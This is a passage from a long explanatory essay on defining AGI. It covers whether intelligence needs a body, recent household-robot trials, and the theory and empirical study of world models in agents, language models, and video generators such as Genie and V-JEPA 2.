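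Ma and Narayanan think a system with enough data and computing power could learn physical intuition, the sense of how objects move, fall and resist, without a body. They cite programs that learned physical concepts such as gravity from images alone. Their main concession is that this would be extremely inefficient, and that an embodied sensory experience "may be the only tractable way". They also expect AI to arise first in embodied form, because a consistent simulated world is so hard to build. So far the order looks more like the reverse, since agents that work inside computers are well ahead of household robots.

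Recent robotics results suggest that they conceded too much. According to Figure's *Project Go-Big*, the company's humanoids learned to navigate cluttered spaces using only first-person video recorded by people. The low-level controller described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* learned entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments with widely varied conditions, and then worked on physical robots. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025) quotes a similar result for V-JEPA 2, a world model from LeCun's team at Meta that learned mostly from web data and a little robot data. It could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories without any data from those laboratories.

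In each case, much of the learning took place before the system controlled the robot. But people with bodies recorded the video, engineers wrote the laws of physics into the simulator, and V-JEPA 2 needed some robot data. A system can evidently learn a good deal from physical experience other than its own. It is not yet known whether it could learn enough this way to need no physical experience of its own.

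### Whether the conclusion follows

Ma and Narayanan's conclusion rests largely on their definition of intelligence as mastery over "one's environment", which directly implies that an agent in a digital environment needs no physical intuition. Anyone who thinks a general intelligence must be able to handle physical settings, such as kitchens, will reject the definition before considering the argument.

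Ma and Narayanan can defend their four properties on the grounds that they derived them from five established definitions. But one of those definitions, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". An agent that masters only the internet has mastered one environment, though a large and varied one. Ma and Narayanan are writing about intelligence, but the "G" in AGI stands for "general", and their wording leaves out that breadth.

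Their title makes two claims, and they support the claim that a body is unnecessary better than the claim that grounding is necessary. To show that a body is unnecessary, they need only one possible agent that is intelligent without one. They have shown this if the four properties are enough for intelligence and a single digital agent can have all four together. To show that grounding is necessary, they must also rule out intelligence by any other route, but the five definitions establish only that the four properties are sufficient. They add that prediction alone would satisfy none of the definitions, which leaves open combinations of abilities that they have not considered.

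Their sense of "grounding" also excludes less than it first appears to. They count training a model on people's ratings of its answers as a way of grounding its sense of better and worse, and developers train most chatbots this way. On their account, an ordinary chatbot mainly lacks interaction. It would be simpler for a working definition to require interaction directly, as Betker does, because outsiders can check whether an agent acts and observes the results more easily than whether its symbols have meaning.

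The money-making agent relies on a helper with hands, a bank account and an identity document to carry out physical and legal acts for it. Many human managers depend on other people in a similar way. Still, the example shows only that a bodiless agent can direct such acts, not that it can do without them.

### Paralysis and motor skill

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature, that intelligence does not require a body. They give the example of Stephen Hawking, who did much of his work while almost completely paralysed. They write that he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations in no way diminished his intelligence. They add that people would also attribute intelligence to a brain in a vat, or to an alien that communicated only by radio. They suspect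 that people require a body only of AI.

Readers objected in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do. If some of those tasks involve motor control, he argued, it is odd to call including them a human-centred bias. Will Conner quoted the passage about Hawking and objected that Hawking was an embodied person who acted on his own initiative, with technological help, and so was quite unlike a brain in a vat. As Conner understood it, people who ask for embodiment care about adaptive responses to feedback from an environment and have no special attachment to human bodies.

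Conner is right about how much the example can support. Hawking's case shows that someone can lose nearly all motor skill and remain generally intelligent, but not that someone could become intelligent without ever having had a body. Hawking could see and hear, and he acted through his speech device and other people. He also grew up able-bodied and became ill at about 21, so he had already learned about objects by handling them.

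People who have had severe motor impairments since infancy are better evidence on that question. Many children with spinal muscular atrophy never stand or walk, and their intelligence is generally normal. This counts against the idea that a child must crawl, walk and climb to develop a mind. But most of these children can use their hands to some extent and have all the ordinary senses, so they are still very different from a program on a server.

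A definition of AGI that required motor skill would imply that a paralysed physicist lacked general intelligence, which conflicts badly with ordinary usage. Requiring physical understanding instead avoids this problem. A mechanic who can no longer move her arms can still look at an engine, tell an apprentice which bolt to loosen and notice if the apprentice chooses the wrong one. An AI that could do the same through a camera would solve The Gradient's car problem in the sense that matters for intelligence, even though someone else would have to do the physical work.

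### Coffee and a degree

Some proposed tests of AGI require a machine to act physically. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a robot should walk into an ordinary house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, then work out which buttons to press. Nearly any adult visitor could do this, even if the mugs were in a strange place.

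Ben Goertzel's robot student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes in the same way as human students and earn a degree. The test covers far more subjects than the coffee test and lasts for years, which fits Betker's interest in coherence over long periods. How much of a body the robot needs depends on the course. A chemistry student has to handle glassware, while someone studying history online needs little more than a computer, so a lenient university could remove the physical requirement altogether.

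The coffee test has the opposite weakness. A company could train a robot to make coffee in thousands of kitchens until it passed, and the robot might still be unable to make toast. Passing Wozniak's test is evidence of generality only if nobody has prepared the robot specifically for making coffee. Under Aguilera Briones's criteria, a definition should state this kind of condition in advance.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

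Figure, a Californian robotics company, ran a test similar to Wozniak's in September 2026, with different chores. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoid robots to work there without new training. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the chores included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

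In a blind evaluation, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Figure attributes most of the success to earlier training on Index, its large dataset of human behaviour. Robots with the same hardware and task-specific data, but without that training, succeeded 9% of the time. No single test task made up more than 1.9% of Index. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed data from the home where it would work. The new model, Helix 2.5, matched Helix 02's success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much task data.

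The jump from 9% to 56% is good evidence that experience of many human activities helps a robot in an unfamiliar place. However, the trial did not test unfamiliar chores, because the robots had practised these tasks elsewhere. A strict coffee test would require a robot to do a task it had never been taught, in a home it had never seen. A 56% success rate is also low for everyday use. If failures were independent, a household that asked for three chores would get all three done about 18% of the time. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

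Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, reported that an earlier model, π0.5, had a 94% success rate at handling unfamiliar types of object. The rate fell to 74% without training data from the web, and to 31% without one source of data from other robots. These results aren't comparable with Figure's, since a new object is a smaller change than a new home, but they agree with Figure's finding that varied experience from elsewhere makes a large difference.

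Shen and Du (2026) report in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that a household robot called SeeLight S1 fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes in a model apartment in Wuhan. They also report that the first 100 of these robots had entered household testing. Brooks warned in 1991 that researchers can fool themselves with a physical environment too if they simplify it for the robot. The demonstration is weak evidence of how the robot would cope in a stranger's kitchen, even if the model apartment was realistic.

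Companies have also begun to sell household robots and their services. Frandino (2026) reports in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that one firm is offering humanoids as home cleaners in San Francisco. Its rival 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 robot that will arrive with basic autonomy. For unfamiliar or complicated chores, the owner can schedule a remote expert to supervise it. Salvador notes that anyone judging the robot's autonomy must take the expert's involvement into account. The same applies when judging whether a system is an AGI, because a remote operator who takes over the hard parts supplies the ability in question.

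Robots can be very reliable in factories, where their surroundings vary little. During a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours of operation. It did only one job, behind additional safety barriers, so the pilot is little evidence that a robot could pass Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar home.

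Betker estimated that embodiment would take one to two years, a period that ended in June 2026. By then robots could follow spoken requests and carry out long sequences of actions, much as he expected, but they were not yet dependable in other people's homes.

### Driving as a single physical skill

Self-driving cars have progressed much further than household robots. The company Waymo runs taxis without drivers on the streets of several American cities.

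This answers part of LeCun's argument from the learner driver, since machines can now drive in city traffic, but they did not learn to do so in a few dozen hours. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and its engineers have had access to far more driving than anyone could do in a lifetime. LeCun's point about efficiency still holds, although a teenager has had about seventeen years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson.

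A Waymo car has a body, senses a complex environment and acts on it for hours at a time, so it meets even the strictest of the three requirements. The money-making agent on a server fails that requirement, but it could attempt a far wider range of jobs than the car, which can only drive.

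## World models: what they are and when an agent must have one

An agent that meets Betker's definition also needs a world model of its environment, whether it drives a taxi or sells code fixes from a server. Researchers use the term loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together as world models, and says that even a policy can count as an implicit one. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that a paper may report strong progress under one interpretation of the term but not be comparable with work that uses another. Three meanings matter for defining AGI.

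| Meaning | What goes in | What comes out | Example from the cold house |
|---|---|---|---|
| State representation | Observations | The present state | The boiler is off and the pressure is 0.4 bar |
| Action-conditioned predictor | A state and a possible action | The next state | Opening the valve for a minute will raise the pressure to 1.2 |
| Video generator | Earlier frames | Later frames | A hand reaches for the valve and turns it |

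Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a world model as a state representation, which a neural network has if a simple function can compute some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands and represents the robot's position on a floor plan at some point in between. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the position itself. The fact must also be harder to compute from the raw input, or the network hasn't learned it. This definition doesn't require the network to predict what would happen if the vacuum cleaner turned left.

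Betker's agent does need to make such predictions, because it compares the results of its actions with what it expected. But its predictor can leave out most of the world. *World Models* (2026), another survey, says a world model only has to represent enough for useful prediction and control, so the heating robot can ignore the wallpaper. Many predictors therefore work with a compressed summary of the observations. Zhu warns that a system that summarises everything as the same number will predict its next summary perfectly but be useless for making decisions.

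A video generator trained only on footage averages over whatever the people in the footage tended to do. Given a picture of a hand on the filling valve, it can produce a plausible next few seconds, but a planner cannot use it to compare a quarter turn with a full turn. Some generators, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, respond to a user's controls as they produce the scene, so they are also action-conditioned predictors.

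Prediction has been part of the idea of a world model from the start. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed pairing the neural network that controls an agent with a world model, a module that learns to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. A 2018 paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber made the approach influential in deep learning. Their agents learned compressed representations of video games and used them to choose actions, and one agent practised in a simulation generated by its own world model before playing the real game.

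### What a competent agent gives away

None of this shows that an agent needs a predictor. An agent can also learn *model-free*, by repeating whatever actions earned rewards, and Brooks thought the world could serve as its own model. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved, under strong assumptions, only that a good regulator of a system always responds to the same state in the same way. They stated this as a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but even a device that does the same thing whatever happens can meet the condition they proved.

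Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at a sufficiently varied set of goals that take many steps, its policy contains an accurate predictor of its environment, whatever the agent's design or training.

Suppose the family's boiler has locked itself out, and pressing the reset button sometimes lights it. An outsider wants to find out how well the robot knows the odds, without opening it up or asking it. The outsider gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: raise its left hand and then have the boiler light at most five times in ten presses, or raise its right hand and then have it light more than five times. The robot can't influence whether a press works, so the best it can do is bet on the likelier outcome by raising the matching hand.

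The outsider repeats the offer with other thresholds and notes the one at which the robot's choice changes. If it changes at seven, the button probably works about 70% of the time. If the outsider did this for every action in every state, the robot's choices alone would provide a complete predictor of the house, so a robot that bets well must already contain that information.

### The theorem in symbols

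The environment has a finite number of *states* and *actions*. Each combination of state, action and next state has a probability P that taking the action in the first state leads to the next one. For example, P might be 0.7 for getting from "locked out" to "lit" by pressing reset. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities with bounded error. They assume that the probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees the full state. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and does not choose between them at random.

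A goal consists of up to n steps in sequence. Each step is a condition that must hold now, at the next moment or eventually. A goal may include alternatives, such as "refill the system, or find the plumber and report the fault", in which case n is the number of steps in the longest alternative.

The failure rate d is measured relative to the best possible agent, so a hard goal doesn't count against an agent if no agent could do better. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − d times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent would complete a repair 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.04 must complete it at least 76.8% of the time.

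If P̂ is the estimate of P that the outsider gets from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ]

For P = 0.5 and d = 0.04, the estimate is within about 0.23 of the truth at n = 11 and within about 0.07 at n = 101. Because of the square root, halving the error takes roughly four times as many steps.

Even a poor agent must know a lot about its environment if it has any success at very long goals. With d = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at n = 961, P can still be estimated from its choices to within 0.07.

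The guarantee is weak for rare events. With P = 0.01, d = 0.04 and n = 101, the error can reach 0.014, which is more than the probability itself. The agent may therefore act as if the event never happens. For example, an otherwise excellent robot may not have learned that one reset in a hundred floods the kitchen.

### Where the bound comes from

Each attempt in the betting goal takes two steps. The robot must eventually press reset while the boiler is locked out, and the boiler must then light, or fail to light, at the next moment. Raising a hand at the start adds one more step. A goal with N attempts therefore has 2N + 1 steps, so n = 11 allows five attempts and n = 101 allows fifty.

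If the boiler lights with probability P = 0.7 on each of ten attempts, it will light at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than six" when the threshold is six, but switches to "at most seven" when the threshold is seven. Seven is the median number of successes, and dividing it by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7 for P.

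An imperfect agent can take the worse side of a close bet. With d = 0.5, it can bet on any alternative that is at least half as likely as the other. In this example it could switch sides at six, seven or eight, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Richens and colleagues obtain the general bound by working out how far the switching point can be from the average number of successes. Their proof requires the agent to be competent only at bets of this kind, so the conclusion would hold even if the agent were hopeless at other goals.

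### Agents with only immediate goals

A robot whose goals all concern the next moment needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If it is told to light the boiler, it presses the reset button because no other action is more likely to work. It would do the same whether the button worked 90% of the time or 10%.

In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent pursues immediate goals perfectly, we can't infer anything about the size of any transition probability from its behaviour. Their argument uses an environment where every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so any set of choices is compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1. An agent with only immediate goals therefore does not need a world model of this kind. This may partly explain why Brooks's early robots managed well without one, since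 much of what they did was react to their sensors. The result does not apply to an agent that has to keep a repair going for a week, because that goal is not immediate.

### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where an action could lead to at most five next states. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then estimated P from the agents' choices, using a simpler set of bets than in the proof.

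At a goal depth of 10, the average error was 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and 0.066 for those with the most. At a depth of 50, the corresponding errors were 0.157 and 0.034. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error of the most experienced agents only to 0.031. Most of the remaining error probably came from what the agents themselves had not learned, which deeper goals cannot correct.

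Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's assumption. The average error still shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts for the worst case. This is encouraging, because real agents are also likely to be good at some long goals and useless at others.

However, every agent in the experiment was model-based. Each built a predictor from its experience and planned with it, and the researchers hid that predictor from their method. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model already known to be there. Only the proof supports the claim that a competent model-free agent must also have acquired one.

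### Competence in patches

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that some unevenness is unavoidable. They consider agents that choose without randomness and look only at the goal and the present state. Unless such an agent is perfect, for any failure rate below 100% there is a sufficiently long goal at which it fails more often than that. So we can't assume a fixed failure rate d and make the recovered model as accurate as we like by increasing the goal length n.

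Lu and colleagues instead check the agent's competence at bets about one transition at a time, which gives a guarantee for that transition alone. At a planning horizon of 100, their bound on the error was 0.67%, versus about 5.3% from the original theorem. They also tested an agent in a maze with 625 states. The agent consistently fetched a key and unlocked a door when these were at places that had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at places that had failed. The check requires a good estimate of the true P, from a simulator or records of past behaviour, so it would be hard to do in an unfamiliar house.

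Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar conclusion for agents that only have to bet well on average and may choose at random. However, the guarantee covers only the average error of the recovered model. Nayebi emphasises that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. The recovered model can predict what will happen if the robot presses reset, but it generally cannot determine whether the boiler would have lit last night if the robot had pressed reset instead of waiting.

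### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues left open whether an agent could avoid learning about its environment by acting at random, and what happens when it can observe only part of that environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases.

For random choices, the outsider looks at which hand the agent is more likely to raise, and at what threshold this changes. The result now requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin over every bet would still succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The bound also becomes looser. For P = 0.5 and d = 0.04, the two theorems give these limits on the error:

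| Steps in the goal (n) | Attempts | No randomness (Richens and colleagues) | Random choices allowed (Cifuentes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The error bound of 0.57 guarantees nothing, since any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of a true value of 0.5. With fifty attempts, randomness matters much less.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomise. The outsider can offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, such as three successful presses in a row or five failed ones. These bets avoid the long lists of alternative sequences in the original goals, and the error shrinks faster for long goals.

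The result extends to hidden states only if the goals refer to the true states, which the agent cannot see. A blindfolded robot could meet such a goal by choosing the correct hand as its opening bet and then wandering around pressing things at random. With unlimited time, it would eventually press reset often enough, though it might not notice that it had succeeded. It needs knowledge only for the opening bet. If the goals referred to what the robot observes, and everything looked the same to it, it could be a perfect agent and know nothing about the house. Cifuentes leaves open what an agent must know when its goals are about observations.

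*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) asks what such an agent must remember when it enters one of several environments without being told which. For example, a robot might enter either of two houses where the gauge shows the same low pressure, but one has a leaking pipe and the other a faulty valve. If the robot has to do different things in the two houses, and does nearly as well as possible in both, then its memory must differ between them by the time it has to choose. Nayebi reaches a related conclusion about agents that see only part of their environment. Competence therefore implies some memory as well as a world model.

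Memory can distinguish the two houses without containing a full predictor of either. To show that it contains one, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory holds enough information to estimate how well each action would do at a set of short test goals.

### Information is not planning

Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an outsider could use the betting method to recover P from an enormous table that lists a good action for every goal in every situation, even though the table never predicts anything. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it just looks up the next board in a table, even when it is always right. By their standard, whether a system has a model depends on how it works internally as well as on its competence.

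In a rich environment the table would be far too big to store, so a successful agent probably has to compute something more like a prediction. This is a sensible practical argument, but the theorem doesn't prove its conclusion.

The theorem also assumes an environment much simpler than a home. Thirty devices that can each be on or off have more than a billion combined states, too many to recover a separate probability for each state and action. The theorem assumes fixed probabilities too, but a home's change as pipes corrode and valves wear out. Richens and colleagues expect the constraints on agents to be even stronger in more realistic environments, though they haven't proved it. They conclude that where nobody can feasibly learn the dynamics in advance, an agent has no guarantee of success at long tasks and will have to do some of its learning while acting, and Sutton would agree.

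### Whether a definition has to list it

If competence implies a world model, a definition of AGI might not need to mention one. Any system that met a performance definition requiring success at long and varied goals would already have a world model. Such a definition would be simpler, which is one of Carnap's criteria, and probably easier to apply. Richens and colleagues argue that assuming competence is more defensible than assuming a world model, because people can measure competence.

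This doesn't make the world model redundant in Betker's definition, because the definition requires coherence, not success. A coherent agent can still have a failure rate of 1, and the theorem then implies nothing about what the agent knows. Betker also asks for quick inference. Even if an outsider can extract a predictor through thousands of bets, the agent itself may not be able to consult it quickly, or at all.

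Whether a performance definition implies a world model depends on its tasks. A set of unrelated questions with immediate answers is closer to the goals in the second theorem, and a system could answer such questions well without being able to predict the consequences of its actions. "Most economically valuable work", as in OpenAI's charter, includes projects that last for months, so a system that meets that definition is much more likely to need a world model.

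Someone who wants to keep the world model on the list can still use the theorem to set the accuracy threshold that Betker leaves out. A definition could state how long the agent's goals should be and how often it may fail. The bound would then give the minimum accuracy of the agent's world model in an environment that meets the theorem's assumptions. In a real house, nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do, so the definition would need a human standard instead, such as the success rate of an experienced plumber.

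## How reliable the world models in trained systems are

Betker asks for a "robust" world model without saying how to recognise one. In June 2024 he suspected that existing world models were already good enough for AGI, and he expected them to become more robust with scale. A reasonable test is whether a model still predicts correctly when something differs from its training, because the environment has changed, someone has forced the agent off its usual path, or the agent is trying an action it has never seen. For example, a heating robot that has observed a thousand ordinary refills can predict the next one without a robust world model, but it needs one to predict what will happen when the usual valve jams.

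The theorem about competent agents applies only to agents that succeed at many long goals, so researchers have to test a particular trained network or look inside it to find out whether it has a world model.

### An Othello board that nobody described

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes an early attempt to look inside a trained network for a world model. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs it encloses in a line. The researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "A4" to predict a legal next move. They gave it no rules or picture of the board, and the game has far too many possible sequences to memorise. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which analyses the same network, the training games consisted of randomly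 chosen legal moves, so predicting them didn't require learning good play.

The discs determine which moves are legal, so keeping track of them would help the network predict moves. The researchers trained probes, small functions that read a fact from a network's internal activity, and used them to recover the contents of each square. They then edited the activity as if a disc had changed colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

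Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features.

These results are strong, but they come from a very well-defined world. Othello's rules never change, and a list of moves completely determines the board. The Gradient's essay points out that playing Othello, unlike sweeping a floor, can be done with pen and paper.

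### Taxi routes over impossible streets

The share of moves that are legal can also be a misleading measure of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

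Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer sequences. They assume a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and they test two things:

- *Compression.* Two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. If two taxi routes end at the same corner with the same destination, every onward route that is possible after one is possible after the other.
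- *Distinction.* Two histories that lead to different states should allow different continuations. The researchers find the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other, and check whether the model separates the states in the same places.

The random column-picker fails the distinction test completely, since it treats every board alike.

For their main experiment, the researchers turned records of real taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of compass directions on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate models on the shortest routes, slightly altered shortest routes and random walks. Each model received an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn.

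Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the real street map, although they did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the models' predicted turns were legal, they usually found the shortest path, and probes could apparently recover the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that the models' routes implied, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

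### A good map and a lost driver

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the model trained on random walks, the most accurate of the group, and found a good map there.

| What Beckmann and colleagues checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Can a simple readout identify an intersection from the model's activity? | Yes for 99.6% of intersections, with at least 90% accuracy |
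| Does an intersection's representation contain exactly the right set of legal turns? | Yes for 99.4% of intersections |
| After a turn, does the representation of the correct next intersection grow most? | Yes for 76.6% of streets; it is among the top five for 93.3% |

The model also uses this map. When the researchers changed the model's internal position to an intersection beside the destination, it could complete the journey from there. A separate signal, which they call a goal compass, encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

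The model's weakness is keeping track of the taxi's location. It packs 4,516 intersections into a small part of its internal space, so their representations overlap. Normally the signal for the true intersection is much stronger than the signals for the others. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, this signal fades and the background noise rises, and the model may act as if the taxi were at another intersection and choose a turn that would be legal there. Often this does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, and the model can correct its position from its memory of recent positions.

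Training had barely prepared the model for the rides in the map-reconstruction test, which typically began 32 moves from their destinations, compared with nine in training. The model reached 81% of these destinations and made an illegal move on 8.5% of the rides. In the harshest detour test, the researchers overrode its choice three times in four and forced the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. It then made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides. Beckmann and colleagues cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure, by removing noise from the position signal without changing the map.

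They also found a problem with the compression test. In 146 pairs of routes, the model located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes, yet 94 of these pairs failed the test because the model lost track of the taxi's position during the long continuations that followed.

The two studies agree about how the model behaves, which is what matters to a passenger. Under Betker's definition, this world model is accurate but not robust. That affects how an engineer would improve it, because it probably needs practice at long and awkward journeys, whereas a model with a bad map would need to learn the streets. A map reconstructed from a system's behaviour can also be much worse than the map the system contains. The detailed evidence covers only the model trained on random walks, and a model trained only on efficient routes might have learned less about the side streets.

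### From street directions to large language models

The models in the taxi study were trained only on strings of directions, and at least one of them had a mental map. Commentators nevertheless often treat the study as evidence about chatbots. For example, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (Jiang, 2026), a Chinese adaptation of an English article on world models, attributes the failure on detours to language models having only verbal descriptions of journeys and no mental map.

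Large language models learn from far more varied text. Zhu explains that they can learn prediction from text that describes a situation, an action and then its result, because the model has to predict the result from what came before. A forum post that reads "I opened the valve and the pressure went up" therefore trains a small piece of a world model.

How reliable these world models are depends on the environment. Even after the extra training in the Qwen-AgentWorld study, more than a fifth of the language model's explicit predictions about command-line tasks were wrong. GPT-6 Astra's best result on ARC-AGI-3, where every environment is unfamiliar, is better evidence of robustness. Both settings are digital. In the article that Jiang translated, Melanie Mitchell says language models often make mistakes when reasoning about space or physical scenes, for instance when a user uploads a map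 and asks about it.

### Simulators that draw the next frame

If a player locks a door in a conventional video game and walks away, the program keeps a record that the door is locked. Google DeepMind's Genie models keep no such record. As TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) explains, Genie 3 has no explicit 3D model and produces 24 frames a second, each from the previous frames and the user's last action. Any consistency has to come from what the network learned in training.

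Vincent Sitzmann of MIT calls the resulting weakness the goldfish problem. In *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026), he describes a version of Minecraft that a video model generates as people play. A player could look at a mountain, look away, then look back and find that it had changed shape or disappeared.

Genie 4, which Google DeepMind released on 27 October 2026, adds sound and lets users change a running scene by typing. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, reports that a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the frames, plans the next steps of an event and checks whether they have happened. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *Genie 4* that objects and details can still drift, especially in longer sessions, and puts the limit at around a minute of continuous interaction. Viewers of the launch footage noticed a castle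 tower that changed from square to round, and a helmet that appeared on a motorcyclist although the prompt said he had none.

A minute is too short for most household repairs, and a planner needs the valve to stay in the same place while the camera is turned away. Popular AI rightly adds that these errors don't prove that Genie 4 lacks an internal representation of space. The taxi model made similar errors despite having a good internal map.

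Google DeepMind has also tried Genie 4 with a robot. Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it draws the scene. This may help produce practice material, but it is a poor way to test a plan, because a caption saying that the robot picks up the cup biases Genie 4 toward showing success, even if a real gripper would slip.

### Predicting less than the whole picture

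Yann LeCun thinks world models shouldn't try to predict every pixel. Someone who sees a glass fall off a table expects it to break, but doesn't predict where each splinter will land. V-JEPA 2, which his team at Meta released in June 2025, works similarly. During training, the researchers hide parts of a video, such as the region containing a rolling ball. The model predicts an abstract summary of the hidden part rather than its pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable detail.

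V-JEPA 2 has successfully controlled robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories, which is some evidence of robustness, although the tasks were limited to picking up and placing objects. Jiang reports that it is not clear whether the model's summaries are rich enough for planning in open environments. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on such models, thinks the main open question is how to tell whether a summary has kept the useful information.

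Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system from September 2025, learns to reproduce pixels. It built a world model of Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practised inside that model, predicting the results of its actions and improving its choices. It learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, including gathering materials and making tools. Every game starts in a newly generated landscape, so Dreamer 4 could not succeed by memorising a route. Its lead developer, Danijar Hafner, says it differs from Genie 3 because it is an agent with a world model inside it.

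That makes it closer to what Betker describes. Collecting diamonds is also better evidence than a realistic video, because a plan built on false predictions would usually fail in the real game. But Minecraft's rules are the same in every landscape, so a new landscape tests only the first half of robustness, which is coping with an unfamiliar place. It doesn't test what would happen if the rules suddenly changed, for example if wood stopped floating or pickaxes broke twice as fast.

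Hafner disputes that LeCun's approach has an advantage in abstraction. He points out that Dreamer 4 also makes its predictions in an abstract space, although it learns from pixels.

### From imagined video to robot movements

A video of a hand lifting a mug doesn't tell a robot how to move its motors. *World-action models* try to close this gap by starting from a model trained on large amounts of video and adapting it to produce robot actions. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* sorts them by what they predict:

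| Design | What happens when the robot acts |
|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | The model predicts the future scene, then works out which actions would lead to it |
| Joint prediction | The model predicts the future scene and the actions together |
| Representation only | The model uses features learned from video to choose actions, without generating a video |

The main alternative starts from a model trained on images and text. Its training may cover what "pick up the red mug" means, but it has to learn how to do it from scarce robot data. Yilun Du of Harvard, whose team trained a robot model on internet video, makes the same case in *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (John, 2026), saying that language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves. His robots carried out a range of tasks in unfamiliar places, though mostly where nothing else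 was moving, and the team had not yet dealt with factors such as the weight of objects.

NVIDIA's article treats the advantages of video as hypotheses, because nobody has yet cleanly compared matched systems. The best-supported hypothesis may be that predicting video helps during training. Two systems, DreamZero and Fast-WAM, worked best when they continued to learn video prediction alongside robot actions.

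### Looking right and behaving correctly

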